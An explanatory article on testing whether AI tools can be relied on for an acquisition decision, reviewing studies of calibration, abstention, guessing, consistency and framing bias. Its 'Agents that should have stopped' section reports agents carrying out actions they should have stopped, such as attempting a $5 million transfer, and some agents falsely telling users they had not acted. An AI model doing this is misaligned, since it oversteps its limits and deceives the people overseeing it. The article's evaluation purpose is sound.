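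Accuracy depended more on how many linked look-ups a question needed. One of the five-step questions starts from a credit downgrade and seems to require looking up the holdings it affects, the action the fund's mandate prescribes and whether a hedge is available. With the whole room, the models got 92% to 100% of the two-step questions right, 70% to 89% of the three-step ones, 67% to 75% of the four-step ones and 38% to 71% of the five-step ones. Only seven questions had five steps, and the step counts come from Sánchez's design, so some questions may be answerable in fewer steps. Still, a firm that tests a tool by asking for one clause at a time would probably see nearly perfect answers, but a recommendation on Marlow needs much longer chains of look-ups.

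### How to read a confidence bucket

To check calibration, Sánchez sorted the answers into buckets by stated confidence: below 60, 60 to 79, 80 to 89, and 90 to 100. If a model is well calibrated, the average stated confidence in each bucket is close to the share of right answers. The table shows the top bucket in the buried condition and leaves out the few answers without a confidence number.

| Model | Answers in the top bucket | Average stated confidence | Right answers | Gap in points |
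|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 of 114 | 99.0% | 79.6% | 19.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 of 123 | 97.4% | 78.2% | 19.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 4.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 of 122 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 of 123 | 94.0% | 93.4% | 0.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, in both the clean and buried conditions. Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated, with a gap of 4.6 points in the buried condition and none in the clean one. The 4.6-point gap could easily be chance, since there were 81 answers in that confidence bucket. Chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's 17-point gap on 118 answers.

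A less accurate model's stated confidence can be more useful for finding mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol got more questions right than Qwen3.8-Max, but its stated confidence hardly helps find the wrong answers. Suppose a firm accepts every answer with a confidence of 90 or more and sends the rest to a lawyer. With Qwen3.8-Max, it would accept 76 answers, including five wrong ones, and send the lawyer 47, including 27 wrong ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would accept 118 answers, including 22 wrong ones, and send the lawyer only five.

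Good calibration in the top bucket does not extend to the one below. When Qwen3.8-Max stated a confidence between 80% and 89%, its average stated confidence was 84.5%, but it was right 58.3% of the time. For Fable 5, the figures were 85.4% and 65.4%. An overstatement of that size could push an estimate above Marlow's 70% threshold. However, each model gave only about 25 answers in this range, and the questions were about facts in documents. The audit did not test whether any model can estimate the probability of an acquisition's outcome.

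Subtracting 17 points from whatever confidence GPT-5.6 Sol states would not reliably correct its overconfidence, because the right correction depends on the questions. Sánchez also gave most of the models an easy quiz on reading values off charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average in that quiz and was right 97.1% of the time, so its 98% was accurate for charts but far too high for the data room. Subtracting a constant also leaves nearly all the answers with the same score, so the lawyer still can't use the scores to choose which answers to check.

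Older models' stated confidence was also further from their accuracy on harder questions. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that GPT-4o answered 94.8% of high-school biology questions correctly, with an average gap of 2.9 points between confidence and accuracy. On expert-level physics, it answered 43.3% correctly and the gap was 43.4 points. Asking for the confidence in a separate prompt that required no answers cut the physics gap to about 21 points. The models also stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Telling the tool to act as a veteran deal-maker could therefore raise the confidence stated in its report on Marlow without making the report more accurate.

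### How many confident answers were wrong

In the buried condition, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, and 120 of those (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. The models gave 659 answers at that level of confidence in total, so about 18% of their confident answers were wrong. Of the 64 answers with lower confidence, 47 were wrong. Low confidence is therefore a strong reason to check an answer, but the models rarely reported it.

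Even the 72% depends on a disputed grader, Sánchez's program, which looked for the expected text inside each answer and could reject "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring that accepts equivalent wording cuts the share to about 50%. Sánchez then reviewed 84 answers without seeing which model had written them or how the program had graded them. Sánchez rejected four of the 34 answers that the rescoring had changed from wrong to right, so the rescoring is somewhat too generous and the true share probably lies between the two figures. The same corrections would probably narrow GPT-5.6 Sol's 17-point gap.

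Grading errors can also favour particular models. The answer key for one question required a detail that the question had not asked for. Three of the six models happened to include it, and they earned all 12 passes on that question.

The audit's "confident wrong" rate needs similar care, because it ignores stated confidence. It is the share of all a model's answers that were wrong and came before the model had used up its search budget. Fable 5 used up its budget in 55% of the buried runs. It got 22% of the buried questions wrong, but its "confident wrong" rate was only 5.7%, down from 10.6% in the clean condition. Taken alone, those two rates would make the model look safer when the evidence was buried.

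The audit also does not show whether the models would have declined to answer if given the option. The required format did not include one, so they had to answer every question. With different instructions, they might have declined to answer some of the questions they got confidently wrong.

Sánchez, the sole author, works for Toryx, which plans to test a system for linking answers to their sources and so has a commercial interest in finding that stated confidence is not enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the models in the audit, so the percentages for individual models are out of date. Any firm can still repeat the procedure on a current tool with about 40 questions whose answers it already knows.

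### When two vendors' models agree

A buyer who distrusts one model's confidence might also consult a model from another company and proceed only if both recommend it. Their agreement is less informative if they tend to fail on the same questions. Sánchez measured this tendency with a correlation, φ, which is 0 when the two models' failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. Across all pairs of models in the buried condition, φ averaged 0.43, or 0.21 under the revised scoring.

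If each model errs with probability *q*, the chance that both err on the same case is

*q*² + φ*q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose two models each make the right go/no-go call on 75% of deals, so the error rate *q* is 0.25. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 56.3% of deals and both are wrong on 6.3%. They therefore agree on 62.5% of deals and are right on 90% of those. If the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.21, they are right on 86% of the deals where they agree. If φ is 0.43, both are wrong on 14.3% of all deals, and they are right on only 82% of the deals where they agree.

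So agreement still raises the chance of a correct decision above 75%, but the increase is about half to three-quarters of what it would be if the errors were independent. Li and Hai also found related errors in a much larger set of approve-or-reject votes. Sánchez does not make this calculation and concludes only that the failures are positively correlated, because the two scorings disagree so much on the amount of correlation.

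The correlation measures whether models fail on the same questions, even if their wrong answers differ. Two models that both misread a loan balance may give different figures, which would alert the buyer. But a go/no-go decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

### Predicting success before starting

Before relying on a tool for a case like Marlow, a firm would also want to know whether the tool can do the job. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its chance of success, but most gave higher estimates, on average, to the tasks they solved than to those they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, although the Claude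 models did improve.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. Completing a contract earned a dollar, failing cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. A model following the threshold rule should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them, so accepting every offer would break even on average.

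GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as the failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract and made money. It had become more cautious but no better at recognising which contracts it could complete. Only some of the models learned from failure in this way, and all of the models were still overconfident after nine contracts.

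Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the models' own estimates. The models lost money because those estimates were too high. A tool could likewise apply the 70% rule to Marlow correctly and still recommend a bad purchase because its estimate was too high.

The third experiment used longer software tasks, in which a model could take up to 70 actions and restated its chance of success after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their estimates rose gradually even on tasks they went on to fail. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and models with a reasoning mode did no better than those without. If document review works the same way, a tool's confidence after reading 200 documents is no more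 reliable than its confidence after reading 20.

It is unknown whether the same is true of go/no-go decisions on business data. All the tasks in the study were programming, and the newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two experiments ran with reasoning switched off so that the models could not solve the task before estimating their chances of success. The study also did not compare the models with people, and lawyers and accountants may overrate their chances too.

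### Agents that should have stopped

Declining to recommend is different from recommending no-go. A no-go on Marlow gives up a possible 6 million, whereas an abstention returns the decision to a person, who can ask the seller for the missing document. A tool that recommends no-go in every uncertain case will reject good deals, even though it looks careful.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to stop, using 263 pairs of office-type tasks in simulated software. In one version of each task, the agent should do the work. The other version has a single change that makes the work wrong or unsafe, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one pair, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where the agent should stop, the file is marked 2024 but the registry lists 2025 as the approved version.

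An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models did the work correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but stopped in only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped.

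Conflicting evidence, the kind of problem most relevant to a data room, was the hardest of the eight types. The average score on those pairs was 28%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 40%. The agents did much better when the problem was a missing tool, scoring 67%. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the result that should have stopped it, so better search would not have prevented those failures. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-5.6 Luna.

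Higher stakes did not make the agents more careful. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only required a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. A buyer therefore can't assume that a tool will be more cautious about a 20 million acquisition than about a routine summary.

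Models with similar overall scores can make different kinds of mistakes, which matters when one kind does more harm than the other. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, practically the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it stopped correctly 79.0% of the time and acted correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 65.4% and 90.5% for Gemini. If an unnecessary stop takes a few hours of a lawyer's time and a missed one could cost 14 million, Opus's balance of errors suits Marlow better.

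Skill at completing tasks did not make a model good at stopping. Within each model, success on one version of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. A firm that upgrades its tool because the new version completes more tasks should therefore test separately whether that version still declines when it should.

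In about a fifth of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it went ahead without warning the user. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but did not say that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, it carried out the action and then told the user it had not.

Liu and colleagues used language models to generate the tasks and to judge the agents' replies, and ran each task once per model. Human reviewers rated between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, so the tasks are probably sound. But they are simpler than an acquisition decision. Each task has one clear flaw and a known right response, whereas the evidence on Marlow might be 80% complete, and reasonable lawyers could disagree on whether that is enough.

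### Guessing instead of declining

If Marlow's documents do not give the size of the pump market, a model may supply a figure from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models guess in that situation. The benchmark launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics chosen for their economic relevance. A revised version in October 2026 dropped the questions that had become too easy.

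The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer, and it varies widely between models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, shared by Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

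The effort setting may matter too. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon had a higher rate than Argon at launch. Artificial Analysis had tested Carbon at high effort for that launch. A buyer should therefore look for the rate at the setting the tool uses.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers and declines or partly answers the other 12. A model that answers only 50 correctly and has a rate of 4% gives two wrong answers and declines or partly answers 48. The first model is more useful to someone who will check every answer anyway, and the second to someone who will not.

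Neither high accuracy nor a low guessing rate is therefore enough by itself. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it does not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%, but a model can get a low rate by declining most of the questions it cannot answer, however many there are.

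These results concern facts the models remember, while a data-room tool mostly works from documents it can read, so a low rate here does not show that a tool will notice a missing side letter. The tests by Roig and by Miao and colleagues, in which the documents did not contain the answer, are closer to that problem. The rates do show that some leading models can decline far more often than others, so a firm can choose a tool partly on this basis.

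Models may guess partly because of how developers test them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a refusal earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average.

A different scoring rule removes that incentive. Artificial Analysis uses one in its Decision Index, which tests models on choices about documents such as invoices and résumés. The rule can be derived as follows. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and passing the question to someone else earns a fixed amount *t*. A model that puts probability *p* on its answer should then answer when *p* is above *t* and pass the question on otherwise. Users differ in how much a hand-over is worth to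 them, so the score averages the result over every *t* from 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 100, this comes to

score = 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²),

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A tool that is right 65% of the time scores an average of 68.0 if it always states 90% confidence (99.5 when right, 9.5 when wrong) and 71.1 if it states 65% (93.9 when right, 28.9 when wrong). The average is highest when the stated confidence matches the tool's actual accuracy. A firm could apply the rule to any facts it can verify, such as the rents and loan balances in its past deals, and compare tools by their scores.

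## Tests of whether the same case gets the same recommendation

That scoring rule needs questions with known answers, and nobody knows beforehand whether buying Marlow would be right. A firm can still test whether the tool gives the same advice twice. The firm keeps the documents and the decision fixed, changes only what should not matter, and counts how often the recommendation reverses. Researchers usually change the order of the options, the wording of the question or the role they assign to the model, such as investor or industry expert. They also repeat the identical question.

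In this invented example, the firm runs the tool on Marlow's 200 documents 40 times, ten times with each of four questions.

| Question | Runs out of ten that favour buying |
|---|---|
| Should the firm buy Marlow or decline? | 8 |
| Should the firm decline Marlow or buy it? | 5 |
| Which would be the bigger mistake, buying or declining? | 6 |
| The opening question again, with the model told to act as a veteran investor | 9 |

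If the tool recommends buying in 80% of runs, two runs of the same question disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). "Buy" recommendations fell from eight to five when "decline" came first, which suggests that the order also has an effect, although with only ten runs per question the gap could be chance. A firm that asked the opening question once would probably have read "buy" and seen no sign of either problem.

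Identical questions get different answers because a model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness, but some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* that tiny rounding differences between computers can change an early word and then everything after it. Vendors also update their models, so the advice on Marlow could change between March and June even if the folder stays the same.

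The repeated runs have to start from the documents. If the firm saves the findings of one run and repeats only the final question, it learns how consistent the model's recommendation is given those findings, but any side letter the tool missed in the first run will be missing from every repeat.

Reversals matter less when the case is close. At a 72% chance of success, buying Marlow gains 0.4 million on average, and at 68% it loses 0.4 million. A tool whose estimate moves between those figures will switch between go and no-go, but neither answer is a costly mistake. If the estimate moves between 50% and 90%, the firm can't tell whether to expect a loss or a gain of 4 million. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) similarly distinguishes superficial tie-breaking from true distortions of judgment, and classifies a model's preferences as robust, fragile or indifferent.

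Unstable advice is also easy to abuse. Camuffo and colleagues warn researchers against trying one prompt after another until the model produces the result they want. A manager who wants a deal could do the same without falsifying any documents. If the tool returns "go" in only 30% of runs, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one "go" to show the board. The firm should fix the questions and the number of runs in advance, and report all the answers.

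### Business models compared in pairs

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, tested language models from five developers on two samples of 60 business models, which are descriptions of how a company would make money. AI had generated one sample, and the other came from a competition. The language models compared two businesses from the same industry and picked the one they judged more likely to succeed. The researchers varied the prompt and the assigned role, and presented the pairs in both orders.

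A language model is consistent on a pair of businesses if it picks the same one regardless of which is presented first. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the highest consistency on the AI-generated sample was 80.9%, for GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Claude 2 with a basic prompt reached 42.2%. On the competition sample, consistency ranged from 29.9% for GPT-3.5 to 78.1% for Llama 3.

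Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 made the same choice in both orders less than half the time. Tossing a coin would produce the same choice half the time, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain the result. The models must often have picked a business because of its position in the question.

The consistency figure also allows a rough estimate of how often a model departs from its own preference. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, shows how to do this without knowing the right answers. In the simple case, the error rate *e* is the same in both orders. If the errors are also independent, the two answers disagree with probability

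2*e*(1 − *e*).

GPT-4 Turbo's answers disagreed on 19.1% of pairs, which gives an *e* of about 11%. Claude 2's disagreement rate was above 50%, the highest the formula can produce, so no value of *e* fits. Li's method for such cases allows a different error rate for each order and estimates both rates from repeated comparisons. Neither version detects consistent mistakes, so a model that picks the worse business every time has an estimated error of zero.

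Doshi and colleagues then pooled the answers across models, roles and prompts, and ranked the businesses by how often they won. These rankings were much closer to those of human experts, with a correlation of about 0.67 in both samples (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation based only on rank order was 0.46 for the AI-generated businesses, similar to that of non-experts, and 0.72 for the competition entries.

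Picking the top business in each industry was harder, and the pooled ranking agreed with the experts in five of ten industries in one sample and four of ten in the other. With 60 businesses, an average of six per industry, random guessing would match the experts in about 1.7 of the ten industries. The pooled ranking therefore did better than random guessing, but an investor who backed only its top choice would have differed from the experts in at least half the industries.

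Ranking companies is also easier than making a go/no-go decision. Marlow could be the best of six pump makers for sale and still have a 60% chance of success, when the buyer needs 70%.

Csaszar and colleagues were more favourable, concluding that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Their evidence came from the start-up competition and from an accelerator, a programme that supports young companies. The two studies are compatible, because errors partly cancel across many plans, so a model's ratings can correlate well with investors' ratings even when a fair number of individual ratings are off. A buyer considering only Marlow has no other ratings to offset an error.

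Neither study shows that the models pick businesses that succeed. Nobody had run the AI-generated businesses, so the experts' opinion was the only standard. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, argues that firms will start using AI for strategy where its performance is easiest to measure. Firms can measure agreement with experts in days but must wait years for the result of an acquisition, so they may be tempted to treat agreement as proof of quality.

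The models in both studies are now several generations old, but instability has not disappeared. Camuffo and colleagues still found it substantial in simple evaluations of business texts, and attribute it to phrasing, context, random sampling, the way software extracts the answer and disagreement between models. Progress may also be uneven. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that advanced large models often answer rationally when forming a belief, but become more human-like when stating a preference. A better model might therefore estimate Marlow's chance of success more rationally but be no more rational in weighing a loss of 14 million against a gain of 6 million.

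### What averaging can remove

Pooling works by cancelling errors that differ from one answer to the next. The tool's estimate of Marlow's chance of success can be written as

estimate = true chance + bias + noise.

Averaging *n* independent runs reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, on average, but does not reduce a bias that is the same in every run.

Suppose Marlow's true chance is 60%, so that buying it loses 2 million on average. The tool overestimates this chance by 15 points on average, and its noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single run then exceeds the 70% threshold 69% of the time, while the average of 25 runs exceeds it 99% of the time. Averaging makes the tool far more consistent, but it also makes the tool recommend the bad purchase more often.

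Some biases cancel out if the firm can make them favour each option about equally often. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which models chose the first option 63% of the time across 5,447 prompts, and an option labelled "B" over one labelled "C" 74% of the time. The researchers then pooled answers from randomised prompts, so that each option came first about equally often. The bias almost vanished, with rates of 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama.

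Subtracting a fixed amount for position would work less well than asking in both orders. Yin and colleagues found that models favoured the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor, so the firm would have to know how good Marlow is before it could correct the answer. It can ask in both orders without knowing this.

A preference for a certain kind of company is harder to cancel out, because it applies wherever that company appears in the question. Adding models from other vendors helps only as far as their preferences differ. In the test by Doshi and colleagues, mixing models, roles and prompts brought the rankings only modestly closer to the experts', and increasing the number of evaluations helped more. This result is consistent with the models sharing much of their bias, but doesn't prove that they do.

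### The same strategy for every company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, looked for preferences of this kind. They gave models seven either/or choices in business strategy and varied the company, for example between a start-up and a conglomerate. They also varied the prompt: some versions asked an open question, and others asked for pros and cons. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, they ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

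The models kept giving the same answer on most of the choices. Their answers favoured differentiation (a distinctive product) over commoditisation (competing on cost), using AI to support workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The other choices were between centralising and decentralising, competing and collaborating, radical and gradual change, and exploring new business and exploiting what the company already does well. The models differed notably only on the last of these, according to University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. ChatGPT leaned towards exploring, and other models leaned more towards exploiting.

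Better prompts and more detail about the company had limited effect. Romasanta and colleagues call the result "trendslop", because the models seem to follow management fashion. They attribute this to the models' training text, in which words such as "differentiation" have positive associations while "commoditisation" sounds outdated. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it varied companies and prompts rather than training data.

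Giving every company the same advice is a fault only if the companies need different advice. If nine in ten firms should plan for the long term, a model that always recommends it will usually be right. But a company that will run out of cash in six weeks needs money now, and many successful businesses compete on cost. The models' defaults therefore show that they gave too little weight to the particular company, even though there is no set of correct answers for calculating an error rate.

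Suppose Marlow makes a plain, cheap pump and earns its profit by keeping costs low. A model that leans towards differentiation might rate the company lower for this in every run, and so might the other vendors' models. The seven choices did not include buying a company, so the size of any such effect on acquisition advice is unknown.

The models also tended to recommend both options unless the researchers made them choose one. An acquisition tool could similarly answer "proceed, subject to conditions" on every deal, which would make its advice consistent but useless to the buyer.

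### Opinions inside the documents

The documents can also introduce a slant. Marlow's folder might contain an adviser's report that opens by calling the company, perhaps sincerely, an excellent purchase. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested how much such a sentence changes a model's recommendation.

Researchers collected 8,868 reports by stock analysts, averaging about 4,000 tokens. Each report opens with a rating of bullish (buy), neutral (hold) or bearish (sell). The researchers gave 19 models three versions of the reports: the original, one without the opening sentence, and one with a false rating in that sentence. They prompted each model to act as an investor, analyse the report logically and give its own rating.

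When the sentence giving the analyst's rating was removed, GPT-5.1 still matched that rating on 87.4% of reports, so the rest of the text mostly conveyed the analyst's view. Agreement rose to 94.6% when the sentence gave the real rating. When it gave a false rating, GPT-5.1 adopted the false rating on 33.5% of reports. It would have given that rating without the sentence on at most about 13% of reports, the share on which it had disagreed with the analyst, so the false sentence changed at least roughly a fifth of the ratings.

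In *Fin-Bias*, GPT-4.1 adopted the false rating on 48.8% of reports and Claude Sonnet 4 on 35.9%. The small model Gemma 7B adopted it on only 11.5%, a rate that chance agreement could explain, so larger models are not necessarily more independent. The paper's text gives the average as about 30%, but its figures for the individual models average 38%.

Following an opinion does more harm when the opinion is poor, and the analysts' ratings were poor. Hu and Zhao graded them against later stock returns. By that measure, 30% of the stocks deserved a bullish rating, 40% a neutral one and 30% a bearish one, but the analysts had rated 72% bullish and only 0.3% bearish. The analysts were right 33.1% of the time, whereas always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. Most of the models that saw the analysts' ratings were right 32% to 34% of the time.

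Removing the rating sentence raised the accuracy of the four commercial models by less than one point and lowered that of several small models by about six. Hu and Zhao then removed every sentence containing a strongly opinionated word from a standard list. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 35.9%, and the best model reached 37.7%, still below the 40% from always answering "neutral". Stock returns are so hard to predict that even an unbiased reader might not have done much better, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the slant harms predictions. The results with false ratings are much stronger evidence that the slant affects the models' answers.

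The same data show why agreement with experts is a poor measure of accuracy. Without seeing the analysts' ratings, GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 89.5% of reports but was right on 33.9%. Because most of the ratings were bullish, a model that rated every stock bullish would have agreed with the analysts 72% of the time.

A buyer can use the same method on Marlow by running the tool twice, first with the adviser's full report and then with the verdict deleted and the facts left in. If the advice changes, the tool was probably following the adviser's verdict. It is also safer to leave statements such as "We are keen on this deal" out of the prompt, since Camuffo and colleagues list deference to a user's stated beliefs among the causes of unstable evaluations.

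### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc combine several of these checks in a "reliance certificate" for choices between two options. The certificate is meant to indicate a recommendation's epistemic warrant, which is the range of circumstances in which relying on it is justified. It has four tiers of tests, which might look like this for Marlow.

| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the advice reverses |
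|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Ask whether to buy or decline ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | The presentation, but not the decision | Swap the options, or ask which choice is worse | No Warrant |
| T2 | The case becomes narrower | Add that the largest customer will leave within a year | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The case becomes broader or shifts to a related one | Ask about a valve maker of the same size | Basic Warrant |

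The earliest tier with a reversal determines the category, and a recommendation that never reverses has Strong Warrant. If the recommendation reverses at T0 or T1, the firm has little reason to rely on it. A reversal at T2 means the recommendation depends on a fact that the firm needs to check. For example, if the recommendation changes from "buy" to "decline" on the assumption that the largest customer leaves, the lawyers should look for any agreement that lets that customer leave. A reversal at T3 does not weaken the case for buying Marlow, but it is a reason not to apply the same advice to other companies.

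In the main study, the researchers wrote 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics taken from real chatbot conversations. None had a readily verifiable answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 generated the changed versions, and 18 people checked a sample of 24. Most of them assigned 23 of the 24 to the intended tier. Seven models then answered the questions.

| Model | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong | Correlation with human consensus |
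|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 | 0.59 |

Within each family, the more capable models reversed less often at T0 and T1, but even GPT-5.6 Sol reversed on a quarter of the questions. A reversal is not necessarily an error, because the researchers deliberately included questions where neither option was clearly better.

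The rule is also strict, because a model that gives its preferred answer in 95% of runs has a 40% chance of at least one reversal in ten repeats, which is enough for No Warrant. The certificate records the number of reversals at each tier, so a firm can distinguish one reversal in ten from five.

Vardi and Sedoc compared the categories with human consensus to test whether they mean anything. They recruited 63 people and collected about 21 answers per question. They measured consensus as the difference between the two options' votes divided by the total, so 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity. People tended to agree more on questions where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and it remained after the researchers accounted for how long people took to answer, a rough sign of difficulty.

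The certificate added information beyond stated confidence for five of the seven models. One question was whether it is better for an artist to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B each reported 100% confidence, but both reversed their answers at T0 and T1.

Another test used ten sets of four questions, one for each category, from fields such as hiring and sourcing. Subject experts wrote five of the sets and checked the others. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the intended category for 60% of the questions and GPT-4.1 nano's for 30%. Labeling every question No Warrant would have matched 25%. When the experts had identified a better option, any recommendation that passed both T0 and T1 agreed with them. This is good evidence that stability is informative when a question has a clear answer, though the experts had chosen these questions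 to illustrate the categories.

Human consensus is also an imperfect guide to the truth. People split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, although the evidence clearly points to coal. Warrant categories can also differ widely between models. When asked whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's total cost, GPT-5.4 mini gave a recommendation with Strong Warrant, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave one with No Warrant. A firm that tests only one model may be measuring that model's tendencies more than the strength of the case.

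Both tests used short questions without a folder of documents, so it is unknown how well the certificate works on a case like Marlow. The certificate would take about 30 runs of the tool, a small expense for a 20 million purchase. The automatically generated versions are probably a bigger weakness, because a general-purpose model may miss the facts that decide this deal. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations add their own versions, and note that leaving out an important one can only make the warrant look stronger than it is.

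### Stable but wrong

A recommendation can pass all four tiers and still be wrong. If the side letter is not in the folder, every run will miss it. If a digit is hard to read, the tool may misread it every time, as the agents tested by Tambi and colleagues sometimes did. A model that favours long-term growth in every company will favour it however the firm words the question. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for every recommendation, and advise organisations to test a model on varied decisions to see whether its results are uniformly high.

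A firm can also test whether the tool responds to changes that should matter. It could copy Marlow's folder, triple the debt in the accounts, and run the tool again. It could then restore the accounts, add a letter in which the largest customer gives notice, and rerun the tool. A sound tool should lower its estimate both times and, if the damage is large enough, switch to no-go. If it recommends buying Marlow in all three versions, its consistency on the original folder is no reason to trust it.

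## Audits of whether claims can be traced to their sources

A buyer can also check the advice on Marlow by opening the documents behind it, which may catch a mistake that the tool repeats in every run. How much this helps depends on whether the tool provides citations, receipts or explanations. A citation is a reference that the model generates, such as "supply contract, clause 14". A receipt goes further, because a third party can open it and confirm that it supports the claim. An explanation is the model's account of why it gave its advice, such as advising against the purchase because the largest customer may leave.

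Sánchez points out that a receipt shows what an answer is based on but not why the model gave it. The reader also needs access to the file. Sellers usually close the data room after a sale, so a link into it may not work when a dispute begins. The buyer should therefore agree in advance to keep copies of the cited pages.

### Three valid citations and a false sentence

Suppose the report on Marlow cites three files for this synthesis: "Marlow would lose 38% of its revenue if its largest customer left, and the sale gives that customer the right to leave."

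| Cited file | What it contains |
|---|---|
| December management report | Harrow Water Group provided 38% of the year's revenue |
| Supply contract | Harrow Water Ltd will buy pumps from Marlow until 2029 |
| Side letter | The customer in that contract may cancel it after a sale of Marlow |

All three files are genuine, and the model read each one correctly. But Harrow Water Group owns four companies that buy from Marlow, and only one of them, Harrow Water Ltd, has a side letter. That company accounts for 9% of revenue. The sentence would follow only if the whole group bought under that one contract, and none of the files shows that it does. The revenue at risk is less than a quarter of the stated amount, and the overstatement might lead the buyer to turn down a good deal.

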